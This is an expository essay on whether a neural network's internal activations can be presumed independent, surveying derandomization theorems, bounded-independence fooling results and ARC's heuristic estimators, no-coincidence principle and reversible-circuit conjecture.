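The classical approach is to seek a single generator that works for all inputs. Chen and Tell (2021), in *Hardness vs Randomness, Revised*, divide the resulting theorems into two kinds. Some assume that a problem is hard for circuits, which can differ for each input length, and give deterministic algorithms that are correct on every input. Others assume only that the problem is hard for ordinary algorithms, which use one program for all lengths, but give deterministic algorithms that may fail on some inputs. A 1998 theorem by Impagliazzo and Wigderson is of the second kind. It states that if some problem solvable in exponential time has no randomized polynomial-time algorithm, then every problem in BPP has a deterministic subexponential-time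 algorithm that works on almost all instances, at least for infinitely many input lengths.

Chen and Tell link the two kinds of hardness input by input. In his comments on their paper, Goldreich explains that some algorithm computes their hard function f in polynomial time, but no randomized algorithm computes it in a smaller polynomial time. Let A be a randomized algorithm whose coin flips we want to remove. On a given input x, the deterministic version of A can fail only if a fast algorithm related to A computes f on that same x. Chen and Tell's generator depends on x and the description of a circuit for f as well as on the seed, so its output needs to look random only to A running on x.

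In the Nisan–Wigderson proof, a test that detects the dependence leads to a circuit that approximates f across all its inputs, whereas here a test that succeeds for one x leads to the value of f at that x. This requires a more specific assumption, that f is hard to compute on each input for which one wants a guarantee.

*Unstructured Hardness to Average-Case Randomness* (Chen, Rothblum and Tell, 2022) weakened the assumptions behind results that allow failures on rare inputs. One sufficient assumption is that, for some δ > 0, uniform circuits of size 2^(O(n)) and depth 2^(o(n)) can compute a function that randomized algorithms can't compute in time 2^(δn). "Uniform" means that a single algorithm constructs the circuits for all input lengths.

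Recent work has focused on how much removing randomness slows an algorithm down. In 2025, Ball, Chen and Tell studied "free lunch" derandomization, in which the deterministic algorithm takes barely longer than the randomized one and errs only on inputs that no efficient procedure can find. Earlier proofs relied on one-way functions and a rather artificial additional assumption. Ball and his colleagues replaced the additional assumption with several alternatives that are more natural. Each alternative assumes that some function is hard on inputs from every distribution that an efficient algorithm can sample, and they showed that this kind of hardness is also necessary for free lunch derandomization.

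For a single trained network, an instance-wise guarantee would be enough, with the network's description as the input x. But Chen and Tell's theorem is about random inputs that a generator supplies, and it doesn't establish whether the activations inside the network look independent. To use hardness to justify presuming that they are, someone would have to identify a hard problem that any test detecting dependence among them would solve.

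## The view that independence is justified relative to an observer

Theorists can prove that a distribution looks independent to weak enough tests. They need to assume, without proof, that some problem is computationally hard only when the tests are powerful. The best argument for presuming independence inside a neural network relies on the weak-test case, because the only test that matters is the rest of the network.

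### The network as generator and test

Suppose we cut a network after one of its layers. The random input then corresponds to the seed of a pseudorandom generator, the layers before the cut to the generator, the activations at the cut to its output, and the layers after the cut to the test. The joint distribution of the activations only has to resemble the product of their marginals, not the distribution of coin flips.

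On this view, whether the activations are independent enough depends on the later layers. Braverman similarly argues in *Poly logarithmic independence fools bounded depth boolean circuits* that whether bits are random enough depends on the program that uses them. Critics could object that neurons in a layer share their inputs and must therefore be dependent. A defender of this view can agree, but reply that the dependence affects the estimate only if the later layers respond to it.

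The defender also has an easier task than a cryptographer, who has to consider every efficient algorithm, including ones nobody has written yet. Someone estimating a network's average output only has to consider that network, whose weights are known. It has a fixed number of layers and neurons, and each neuron only takes a weighted sum and applies a simple function to it. If the activations contain a dependence that only a much longer computation than the network's could find, the estimate is still accurate.

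The class F is more useful if it contains every function that later layers of the same shape could compute, with any weights, than if it contains only the function they actually compute. If F contains only that function, indistinguishability just means that the estimate is right, which is what we wanted to establish. A theorem about the larger class would cover whichever weights training produced, even though training adjusts the later layers to the earlier ones.

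### What bounded independence fools

Most of the relevant unconditional theorems concern bounded independence, meaning k-wise independence with k much smaller than the number of variables. The simplest tests they cover are *halfspaces*. A halfspace returns 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, so it is a neuron with a step function in place of the ReLU.

*Bounded Independence Fools Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Gopalan and colleagues, 2009) proved that k-wise independent fair bits fool every halfspace with error ε if k is at least C·log²(1/ε)/ε², where C is a constant. This bound doesn't depend on the number of bits, so the same k works for a thousand bits or a billion.

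Their proof traps the halfspace f between two polynomials of degree at most k. The upper one is never below f, the lower one is never above it, and on independent bits the mean of each is within ε of the mean of f. Let X be independent bits and Y bits that are only k-wise independent. Every term of a degree-k polynomial involves at most k of the bits, so the polynomial has the same mean on X and Y. If q is the upper polynomial, then

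E[f(Y)] ≤ E[q(Y)] = E[q(X)] ≤ E[f(X)] + ε.

The lower polynomial gives the corresponding lower bound. Diakonikolas and colleagues credit the method to Bazzi and note that such *sandwiching polynomials* exist whenever k-wise independence fools f, so any result of this kind can in principle be proved by finding them.

The proof constructs the polynomials for a halfspace in two cases. If no single weight dominates, the weighted sum is close to a Gaussian, and a polynomial in one variable that closely follows a step function is enough. If some weights dominate, the proof sets aside the inputs with the largest weights, about 1/ε² of them up to logarithmic factors. Either the remaining weights are balanced once these inputs are fixed, or these inputs alone almost always determine which side of the threshold the sum falls on.

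The bound is close to the best possible. Benjamini, Gurel-Gurevich and Peled had already shown that k must be at least of order 1/(ε² log(1/ε)), even to fool a simple majority vote. For ε = 0.01, ignoring unknown constants, the two bounds put the required k between about 2,000 and 200,000. A layer of a few thousand neurons might therefore have to be almost fully independent for the theorem to apply at that precision.

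Later layers also contain more than one neuron, and their inputs aren't fair bits. Gopalan, O'Donnell and colleagues (2010) dealt with both complications in *Fooling Functions of Halfspaces under Product Distributions*. Their inputs may be Gaussian, uniform on an interval, or discrete with no very rare values, and different inputs may have different distributions. The ideal is the product of the marginals, as it is for activations. The tests are decision trees that evaluate one halfspace after another, choosing each based on the previous results. For a tree with s leaves and depth d, k-wise independence suffices when k is about d⁴s²/ε², up to logarithmic factors and, for discrete inputs, a factor that depends on the probability of their rarest value.

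If the tree computes the AND of d halfspaces, the bound is about d⁶/ε². But an arbitrary function of d halfspaces may need a tree with 2ᵈ leaves, and then the bound grows like 4ᵈ, which exceeds 10⁶⁰ for a hundred neurons. The theorem is therefore informative only about later layers that combine their neurons in a simple way.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Nelson (2009), in *Bounded Independence Fools Degree-2 Threshold Functions*, studied a quadratic expression, which can also contain products of two inputs, instead of the weighted sum. They showed that a k of about 1/ε⁹ is enough for both bits and Gaussians. To do this, they replaced the sharp threshold with a smooth function that a polynomial can approximate, then showed that the quadratic expression rarely lands close enough to the threshold for the replacement to matter. Before this, nobody knew whether k could be a vanishing fraction of n,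 even for a fixed error. The bound is still large, at around a billion for ε = 0.1.

The results are much stronger for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers, where each AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs. In 1990, Linial and Nisan conjectured that k-wise independence fools such circuits when k is polynomial in the logarithm of the circuit's size, and Braverman proved it in 2009. His proof combines two known ways to approximate a circuit by a low-degree polynomial. One polynomial is close to the circuit on average over uniform inputs, but may be far off on the few inputs that can occur under a k-wise independent distribution. The other equals the circuit on almost all inputs from any chosen distribution, but may take enormous values on the rest. Braverman showed that a slightly larger circuit of the same type can detect the inputs where the second polynomial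 fails. He approximated this larger circuit by a polynomial of the first kind and used that polynomial to suppress the enormous values.

Harsha and Srinivasan (2016), in *On Polynomial Approximations to AC0*, later reduced the k required for a circuit of size s and depth d to (log s)^O(d) · log(1/ε). They cite an example by Mansour showing that k must be at least about (log s)^(d−1) · log(1/ε), so their dependence on ε is optimal.

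The results differ most in how much a small error costs. Constants and logarithmic factors are left out of the first three rows.

| Later computation | Independence that suffices | Cost of making ε ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| One halfspace | 1/ε² | k grows about 100-fold |
| Decision tree of halfspaces, s leaves and depth d | d⁴s²/ε² | k grows about 100-fold |
| One quadratic threshold | 1/ε⁹ | k grows about a billion-fold |
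| AND/OR circuit of size s and depth d | (log s)^O(d) · log(1/ε) | k grows by a fixed amount |

### Networks can count

AND/OR circuits are easy to fool because they are bad at counting. With a fixed number of layers, they need exponentially many gates to compute the parity of n bits. A neural network can compute it with one hidden layer of n threshold neurons. Neuron j returns 1 if at least j of the bits are 1, and the output adds the odd-numbered neurons and subtracts the even-numbered ones. The result is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. A layer of n ReLU neurons can also compute parity, with different weights.

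This small network distinguishes independent fair bits from bits with a fixed parity, which are (n − 1)-wise independent, with an advantage of 1/2. So if the later layers can include a layer of n neurons, k-wise independence with k < n is not enough to fool every choice of those layers. An ordinary MLP has such a layer immediately after the cut. This seems to me the most serious limitation of the unconditional results, because tighter constants or better proofs would not remove it.

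The parity network has n² connections, like any dense layer. In *Fooling Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, Hatami, Hoza and colleagues (2022) obtained an unconditional result for sparser circuits of threshold gates, which they describe as a natural simple model of neural networks. For any depth d and any δ up to 200⁻ᵈ, they built a generator that fools every such circuit with at most n^(1+δ) wires. Its seed length is of order n^(1−δ), and its error is 2^(−n^δ).

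These parameters are far from those of real networks. For depth 2, δ is at most 1/40,000. With a million inputs, the circuit can then have about 1,000,345 wires, whereas a dense layer of that width has 10¹². The guaranteed error is about 1/2, and reducing it to one in a million would require an n with about 52,000 digits.

Hatami and colleagues also give a generator that fools arbitrary functions of s halfspaces, using a seed of √(n(s + log(1/ε))) bits, up to logarithmic factors. The layers after the cut can then be arbitrarily deep and complicated, provided that the first of them has noticeably fewer neurons than there are activations at the cut. Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable, because n halfspaces could copy the n bits and pass them to a function that recognises the generator's output.

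Both theorems concern distributions that Hatami and colleagues designed. Bounded-independence theorems apply to any distribution with the required property, so they are more relevant to activations, which nobody designed.

Better generators for threshold circuits would also be hard to find because, according to Hatami and colleagues, essentially any improvement in their seed length or error would prove new lower bounds for these circuits. When they wrote, nobody had proved that any problem solvable in exponential time with an NP oracle is too hard for constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size. The later layers of a particular network may well be a weak observer, but complexity theorists have proved very little about what networks as a class can't compute.

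### Checking only what the observer can use

A defender might instead measure a particular network's activations and check that they are independent enough. Learning theorists have a similar problem. Many algorithms for learning a halfspace from noisy examples are guaranteed to work only if the examples come from a particular distribution, such as a Gaussian, and no realistic number of samples can confirm this in high dimension.

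Ronitt Rubinfeld and Arsen Vasilyan introduced *testable learning*, which pairs a learner with a tester, and Aravind Gollakota, Adam Klivans and Pravesh Kothari developed it. The tester must usually accept data that are Gaussian. Whenever it accepts, the learner's answer must be nearly as good as the best halfspace, even if the data aren't Gaussian. The tester may therefore miss any departure from the Gaussian assumption that still leaves the learner's answer nearly that good.

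A tester can compare the data's *moments*, which are averages of products of coordinates, with their Gaussian values. This can work because the halfspace lies between two low-degree polynomials, called sandwiching polynomials. The gap between them is also a low-degree polynomial, and its mean on Gaussian data is at most 2ε. If the low-order moments match, the gap's mean on the actual data is about the same, so the upper polynomial is close to the halfspace there too. A learner that fits a low-degree polynomial to the labels can then do almost as well as the best halfspace.

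The same check for a network would compare the mean of each product of up to k activations with the value it would have if the activations were independent. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs to check and about 41 billion groups of four. If we estimate these means by running the network on random inputs, we could have used the same runs to average the output directly. The check is worthwhile only if we can reuse the measurements in many later computations, or if we can work out the means from the weights.

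The moments also have to match very closely. Suppose a layer has 10,000 jointly Gaussian activations with mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.01. With 4,000 samples, the typical error in an estimated correlation is about 0.016, so no individual pair would look clearly correlated. But a single halfspace can easily detect the dependence. An example is a neuron in the next layer that fires if the sum of the activations exceeds 300. If the activations were independent, the sum would have a standard deviation of 100, and the neuron would fire about 0.13 per cent of the time. The actual standard deviation is about 1,005, because the tiny correlations of 50 million pairs add up, and the neuron fires about 38 per cent of the time.

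### Where the hardness would come from

Since bounded independence can't cover dense layers, the defender may have to return to computational hardness. It then matters whether the generator needs more computation than its tests. A cryptographic generator must fool tests that need more computation than it does, while a Nisan–Wigderson generator may need more than its tests.

In a layer-by-layer estimate, the generator at each step is a single layer, and the test is all the layers after it. In a network of twelve equal layers, the first test is eleven times as large as its generator, and the last is the same size as its generator. This is closer to the cryptographic case, which needs the stronger assumption. But the asymptotic theory of cryptography does not guarantee security against a test eleven times as large as the generator, so someone would have to establish it for layers of that particular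 size.

A test no larger than the generator can sometimes invert it. Suppose a layer multiplies independent inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, by a typical invertible matrix, and uses two ReLU neurons per result to keep its positive and negative parts. The next layer can recover the inputs by subtracting one part from the other and multiplying by the inverse matrix. If we redraw the results independently from their marginals, the same calculation will almost never give values of exactly 1 or −1. A later layer can check for these values and so distinguish the real activations from independent ones almost perfectly.

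Cryptographers avoid such weaknesses by choosing functions, such as the multiplication of large primes, that have withstood many attempts to invert them. The early layers of a network are trained to help with a task, not to be hard to invert, and the later layers must be able to use their outputs.

A deep network might scramble its inputs without anyone intending it, since practical ciphers also consist of many rounds of simple operations. But cipher designers choose those rounds with known attacks in mind, and other cryptographers then spend years trying to break the result. A trained network has had no comparable scrutiny. The fact that almost all functions are hard is not evidence that a network scrambles its inputs either, because a layer of weighted sums is very different from a randomly chosen function.

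Applying the complexity-theoretic account to a trained network would require a theorem that bounds how well the network's later layers can detect dependence among its activations. The fooling theorems above don't provide this, because they either assume exact k-wise independence or construct their own distribution. ARC has worked on a simpler case, a two-layer network with random weights in the first layer and trained weights in the second. It doesn't expect its method for random networks, which tracks low-order cumulants, to work there. For the worst choice of second-layer weights, the largest cumulants may be of high order, so omitting them could make the estimate inaccurate.

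### Rare events

Suppose the defender overcomes all these difficulties and proves that a network's activations fool its later layers with an error of ε = 10⁻⁹. Even such a strong result would be of little use for ARC's catastrophe detector, in which three conditions each hold with probability 10⁻⁶. Presuming independence gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ that all three hold, while the guarantee allows anything from 0 to about 10⁻⁹. Over a trillion runs, the estimate implies a one-in-a-million chance of any catastrophe, but the guarantee is compatible with about a thousand catastrophes.

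Theorists who remove randomness from algorithms rarely face this problem because a constant ε is usually enough for them, as Vadhan points out. Cryptographers need a negligible ε, but they rarely have to compare it with another tiny probability.

How much k must grow for a smaller ε depends on the later computation. For AND/OR circuits, Harsha and Srinivasan's bound on k grows only 18-fold when ε falls from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻¹⁸. For halfspaces in general, the lower bound on k at ε = 10⁻¹⁸ is of order 10³⁴, far more than the number of neurons in any layer.

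If the three conditions are exactly independent, there is no error. ARC supposes this in its example, where someone understands the model and its input distribution well enough to know that the conditions are independent. The estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ then rests on knowledge of the structure, not on the later layers' inability to detect dependence.

Estimating the probability in stages (condition 1, then condition 2 given condition 1, then condition 3 given both) does not avoid the problem. If the two conditional probabilities were each within 10 per cent of 10⁻⁶, the product would be within about 21 per cent of 10⁻¹⁸. But if the first two conditions are independent, they hold together in only one run in 10¹², so an error of ε over all runs can become an error of ε × 10¹² among those few. To keep the last conditional probability within 10 per cent, ε would have to be about 10⁻¹⁹, which is smaller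 than the probability of the catastrophe.

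## The view that independence is a default which arguments can overturn

Nobody has proved that the activations of a trained network look independent to its later layers, but ARC's researchers don't think an estimate requires such a proof. They presume by default that two quantities are independent until someone points out how the two are related, and then they revise the estimate.

### Presuming and revising

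A revision can change an estimate completely. Christiano and colleagues point out that the reasoning that predicts N/ln²N twin prime pairs below N also predicts about as many pairs x and x + 1 that are both prime. It therefore gives probability 1 that infinitely many such pairs exist. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

An estimate can be wrong by chance, as when a range we expect to contain one twin prime pair contains none. The probabilities in the argument allow for this kind of error, but not for errors from a relation we have overlooked, as happened with consecutive primes. A probability of 1 here only means that we would be certain if the quantities had no relations beyond those we have noticed.

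Fermat's last theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers for n above 2, shows both kinds of error. For a fixed a and any b up to a, the sum lies between aⁿ and 2aⁿ. Of the roughly aⁿ numbers in that range, a have the form aⁿ + bⁿ and about (2^(1/n) − 1)a are nth powers. If we presume the two properties are independent, the expected number of solutions for cubes is about 0.26/a for each a. The total grows without limit as we include larger values of a, so we would expect infinitely many solutions, about three of them with a below a million.

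A search up to a million finds no solutions. By the same reckoning, the probability of finding none was about 5 per cent, so this could be bad luck. The real reason is that a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability that a solution exists falls from 1 to 0.

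For fourth powers, the revisions are much milder. We first estimate a 2.8 per cent chance that any solution exists. This falls to 2.3 per cent once we check a = 6 and find nothing, and to 1.4 per cent once we notice that multiples of a solution are also solutions. It rises to 1.7 per cent when we allow for the uneven spacing of fourth powers, and to 2.2 per cent when we allow for their remainders on division by 5. Checking a modest number of further cases lowers it to about 0.01 per cent.

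The default is sometimes right even when a great mathematician disagrees with it. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no positive integer solutions, whereas presuming independence predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988.

### Heuristic estimators

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could do this kind of reasoning. A proof verifier takes a statement and a supposed proof, and it gives no verdict on the statement unless the proof is valid. A *heuristic estimator* takes a formal expression for a number X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₘ, and always returns a best guess, written Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₘ), even if the set is empty. It takes a set because a later argument can undermine an earlier one, whereas a single valid proof is enough to establish a statement.

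If one argument shows that a circuit's output is the AND of k fair bits with no apparent relation, the estimated probability that the output is 1 should be 2⁻ᵏ. If another argument shows that two of those bits are almost always equal, the estimate should double.

Christiano and colleagues want the estimates to behave like averages, so the estimate of a constant should be that constant, and the estimate of aX + bY should be a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y. Anyone with a proof that X ≥ 0 should be able to turn it into an argument that prevents negative estimates of X. Repeating or reordering the arguments should not change the estimates. They can state two other requirements only informally. Irrelevant arguments should not affect the estimates, and the estimate of XY should be the product of the estimates of X and Y unless some argument relates X to Y. They know of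 no estimator that meets all six requirements.

Even the requirement about sums rules out some simple candidates. One is an estimator that returns the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. Let A and B be bits about which we can prove nothing useful. The estimator gives 1/2 to each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). But exactly one of these four products equals 1, so their estimates should add up to 1, not 2. Presuming independence gives 1/4 to each.

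The main open problem is to accept valid arguments without also accepting spurious ones. Nobody has defined "spurious", so Christiano and colleagues propose a test of stability. They take a quantity whose estimate experts would be astonished to see change much, such as the number of twin primes below 2²⁵⁶. Some formal version of the standard argument should keep the estimate close to the standard answer, no matter what misleading arguments an adversary adds.

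How near an estimate stays to the default depends on the quantity. SHA-256 is a widely used function that scrambles data into 256 bits. If we presume independence, the probability that at least one 256-bit input produces all zeros is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent. It is easy to find arguments that shift this estimate by around 2⁻²⁵⁶, but an argument that shifted it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in cryptanalysis.

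Permissive rules fail the test. For example, if we could prove any property of the primes and then treat them as a random set with that property, we could reach any conclusion by choosing a suitable property. The candidate that Christiano and colleagues developed furthest for circuits tracks whichever correlations the arguments specify, and it often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

An adversary can also mislead an estimator with true statements. Suppose a sum has 1,000 terms, half of them +1 and half −1, and the estimator presumes each is 0 on average. If the adversary presents a valid argument that covers only the positive terms, the estimate rises from 0, the correct value, to 500. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues don't require that every valid argument improve the estimate.

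### Errors the estimator can't predict

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) added the principle that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Its example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no further information, each digit is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty digits have been proved, the estimate is 78, which is exact.

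Before seeing the second proof, the estimator should have no view on which way that proof will move the estimate. If it did, it should have moved the estimate already. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. The property, which they call *iterated estimation*, is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

A related property, *error orthogonality*, requires that the estimator also be unable to use its estimate of any other quantity to predict the error in its estimate of Y, if that other estimate uses no additional arguments.

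The principle resembles Yao's next-bit test, which also requires that earlier information not help to predict what comes next. To compare them, suppose a predictor takes the bits before Zᵢ and outputs X = 1 to predict that Zᵢ is 1, or X = −1 to predict 0. Its prediction is correct with probability 1/2 + E[(Zᵢ − 1/2)X]. So Zᵢ is unpredictable exactly when the error Zᵢ − 1/2 of the constant estimate 1/2 is almost uncorrelated with the output of every efficient predictor.

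However, the next-bit test requires *every* efficient predictor to fail, while ARC's principle concerns only the estimator and the arguments it has been given. In the three-bit XOR example, an estimator given the first two bits, but no argument connecting them to the third, may still estimate the third as 1/2 without violating ARC's principle, even though the third bit fails the next-bit test. Christiano and colleagues want the estimator to use the arguments it is given, without guessing what other arguments might show.

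Yao's theorem also makes the next-bit test universal, but no comparable theorem exists for iterated estimation. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by treating expressions of the form G(Y | Π) as a special case, while estimating everything else poorly.

To avoid this loophole, the 2024 paper introduces a requirement closer to pseudorandomness, called *multiaccuracy*. For a chosen distribution over expressions Y and a chosen set of predictors X, it requires that E[(Y − G(Y | Π))X] = 0 for each predictor. The predictors play the same role as the class F of tests. Multiaccuracy proved hard to achieve even in simple problems, such as estimating the mean product of n Gaussian variables from two partial calculations. Finding the linear combination of the two that meets the requirement is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem.

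Multiaccuracy also conflicts with common sense. One can estimate the permanent of a matrix from its row sums, its column sums or the sum of all its entries. Combining these three estimates by linear regression gives a multiaccurate estimate, at least for matrices with random Gaussian entries. But for a 3-by-3 matrix with a single 1 and eight zeros, the combined estimate is slightly negative, although a matrix without negative entries can't have a negative permanent. Christiano and colleagues also disliked having to choose a distribution, since they want an estimate to depend only on what one knows. They rejected multiaccuracy as a substitute and had no formal version of their principle that satisfied them.

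### Dividing by 2³⁰

Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives an example of estimation by default in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 ARC post in which he speaks only for himself. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. So λ(10) = +1, because 10 = 2 × 5, and λ(12) = −1, because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The task is to estimate the average of λ(i) over all i up to 2³⁰, about a billion.

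Someone who samples would average λ over m random points. Winer's alternative starts by presuming that λ is +1 about half the time, so the initial estimate is 0. It also presumes that the values of λ at different points are *subjectively uncorrelated*, meaning that a clever gambler with limited computing power who learned one value wouldn't change any bet on the others. Each λ(i) is a fixed number, so the probabilities describe what the gambler can work out, just as one might give a probability of 50 per cent to the trillionth digit of π being even.

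Under these presumptions, evaluating λ at one point tells us about only one of the 2³⁰ terms. If the value is −1, the estimate of the average falls by 2⁻³⁰. (The post gives half this amount, which doesn't match its own formula.) After m evaluations, the estimate is therefore the sum of the m values divided by 2³⁰, not by m.

If the values do behave like independent coin flips, Winer's estimate is far more accurate than sampling. With a million evaluations, sampling has a typical error of about 0.001, while Winer's estimate has a typical error of about 0.00003. Its error would be almost the same with no evaluations, because the true average is almost certainly that close to 0.

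But suppose λ were +1 for 60 per cent of numbers, so that the true average was 0.2. The sampler would estimate this average to within about 0.001. After a million evaluations, Winer's estimate would be about 0.0002, because it includes the surplus of positive values at the evaluated points but still uses an average of 0 for the rest.

Winer acknowledges that such an estimator could perform terribly. Mathematicians have proved that λ averages to 0 in the long run, but not that its values behave as if independent. He claims that if the values don't behave this way, somebody could give an argument explaining why, and the estimator could use it. He makes the same claim for the estimators ARC is now developing. These should match the accuracy of sampling on typical random networks and need such arguments for trained ones.

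### The no-coincidence principle

This view therefore works only if, whenever independence fails badly, there is an argument that shows the failure. If independence could fail badly for no reason, revising the estimate in response to arguments would not correct it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) takes its answer from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians believe statements that nobody has proved. Most believe, for instance, that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π in the long run. Gowers's *no-coincidence principle* holds that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives the example that if 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, there ought to be an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof.

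Something similar happened with prime numbers. In 1853, Chebyshev observed that, up to a given number, there are usually slightly more primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 than primes that leave remainder 1. It took many decades to find an explanation. An even split seems to hold for primes and their powers counted together, and the square of an odd prime always leaves remainder 1, so slightly more of the primes themselves must leave remainder 3. A full proof still depends on strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, but few people would now call the pattern a coincidence.

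Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument from presumed independence for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures. They caution against taking the figure too seriously, because they judged their own arguments without a formal standard. The figure also counts arguments for conjectures whose truth is unknown, so it is weak evidence that every true regularity has an explanation.

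They turn the principle into a property of estimators called *soundness*. An estimator is sound if no set of arguments can irreversibly drive the probability of a true statement to 0, so that some further argument can always raise it again. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. For example, an estimator that always accepts the longest argument is sound, because one can always write a longer one. Soundness is interesting only in combination with the other requirements, which no known estimator meets.

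### A conjecture about reversible circuits

To make the principle precise enough to refute, ARC restricted it to circuits. (It abandoned a first version, about circuits that output 1 on every input.) The final version concerns *reversible* circuits, in which every gate maps its possible inputs one-to-one onto its possible outputs, so the whole circuit rearranges the strings of 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is:

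> There is a polynomial-time verifier V that takes a reversible circuit C and an advice string π and meets two conditions. If P(C) holds, some π of polynomial length makes V accept C. For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, no π makes V accept C.

The advice serves as the reason. ARC suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates each. Each gate acts on three randomly assigned wires and applies one of the 8! = 40,320 permutations of the eight possible three-bit values.

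To see why P(C) would be an outrageous coincidence, treat C as a truly random rearrangement of all 3n-bit strings. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, because the other 2n bits are free. Each has probability 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that ends in n zeros, which we can call a hit. If the outputs are approximately independent, the probability of no hits is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, this is e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

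The calculation presumes independence, and here ARC does rely on complexity theory, citing the conjecture that random reversible circuits with n layers, up to logarithmic factors, are *pseudorandom permutations*, the reversible counterpart of pseudorandom functions. ARC's account of when a coincidence needs explaining therefore relies on the kind of guarantee that its default was meant not to need.

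Even that conjecture doesn't yield the number e^(−2ⁿ). In a truly random rearrangement, a tester would need about 2ⁿ attempts to find a hit. A polynomial-time tester therefore can't distinguish a circuit with no hits from one with the usual number, so indistinguishability by such testers doesn't determine how often P(C) holds.

William He and Ryan O'Donnell proved a result that is weaker in one respect but more useful here, and it needs no unproved assumption. They showed that random reversible circuits with about n·k² layers, up to logarithmic factors, are almost k-wise independent, meaning that the outputs for any k different inputs are jointly distributed almost as they would be under a truly random permutation. If the approximation is close enough, the case k = 2 determines the mean and variance of the number of hits. The mean is 2ⁿ and the variance is at most about 2ⁿ, so by Chebyshev's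 inequality the probability of no hits is at most about 2⁻ⁿ, which is about 0.1 per cent for n = 10. This proves that P(C) is rare enough to meet the 99 per cent condition, but the bound is far larger than 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

For larger n, the figure e^(−2ⁿ) is wrong as a probability for circuits, as ARC acknowledges. A circuit that flips every bit satisfies P(C), because inputs that end in zeros give outputs that end in ones. A random circuit does this if every gate in one layer flips all three of its bits and every other gate does nothing, which has probability 40,320^(−n³). For n = 20, this is about 10^(−37,000), while e^(−2ⁿ) is about 10^(−455,000). ARC takes such discrepancies as a sign that circuits satisfying P(C) have some special structure, and conjectures that a short advice string can always express that structure.

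### Almost NP = coNP

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that can be checked quickly, and in coNP if every "no" has one. A single hit proves that P(C) is false, but there is no obvious short proof that P(C) is true, because there are 2²ⁿ possible hits to rule out.

Suppose the conjecture required V to reject every circuit for which P(C) is false, instead of 99 per cent of random circuits. An accepted π would then be a short proof of P(C). Deciding P(C) is coNP-hard, meaning that one can translate every problem in coNP into it, so all those problems would have short proofs of their "yes" answers. ARC notes that this stronger conjecture is equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC's researchers and most complexity theorists expect to be false.

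The word "satisfiable" in the footnote that shows coNP-hardness should be "unsatisfiable". The reduction turns an ordinary circuit C, which takes n bits and returns one, into a reversible circuit C′ that acts on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. C′ changes nothing if C(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if C(x) = 0. An input that ends in n zeros has z equal to all zeros, so it produces a hit exactly when C(x) = 1. P(C′) therefore holds exactly when no x makes C output 1, which means that C is unsatisfiable. The reduction itself is sound, and it shows coNP-hardness because deciding whether a circuit is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete.

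Requiring only 99 per cent makes V's task much easier, since it can accept any circuit with enough structure to make P(C) plausible. ARC's example is a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. Only 2ⁿ settings of the scrambled bits end in n zeros, and each has probability 2⁻ⁿ of giving a hit, so the probability of no hits is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. Some of these circuits will satisfy P(C) by chance, and V must accept them. The only structure V can use is the unchanged first n bits, so it will probably accept the other 63 per cent too. An accepted π is therefore evidence that P(C) might well be true, but does not prove it.

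ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that satisfies P(C) by luck. Researchers might still find a verifier that seems to work. ARC's researchers also say that a refutation could lead them to doubt that neural networks are explainable in their sense and to change their research direction.

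### No successful test, or no argument so far

Pseudorandomness is a claim about every test in a class, whereas ARC's presumption is only the claim that nobody has yet given an argument relating the quantities. The presumption can therefore be applied to any network without extra work, but it comes without an error bar.

The difference is clear in the circuit (x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3). An estimator with no arguments puts the probability of outputting 1 at 1/16, and it revises this to 1/8 when given the argument that both inner gates use x2. On ARC's view 1/16 was a reasonable estimate until then, but by the standard of pseudorandomness it was never justified, because the circuit's last gate is itself a test that detects the dependence.

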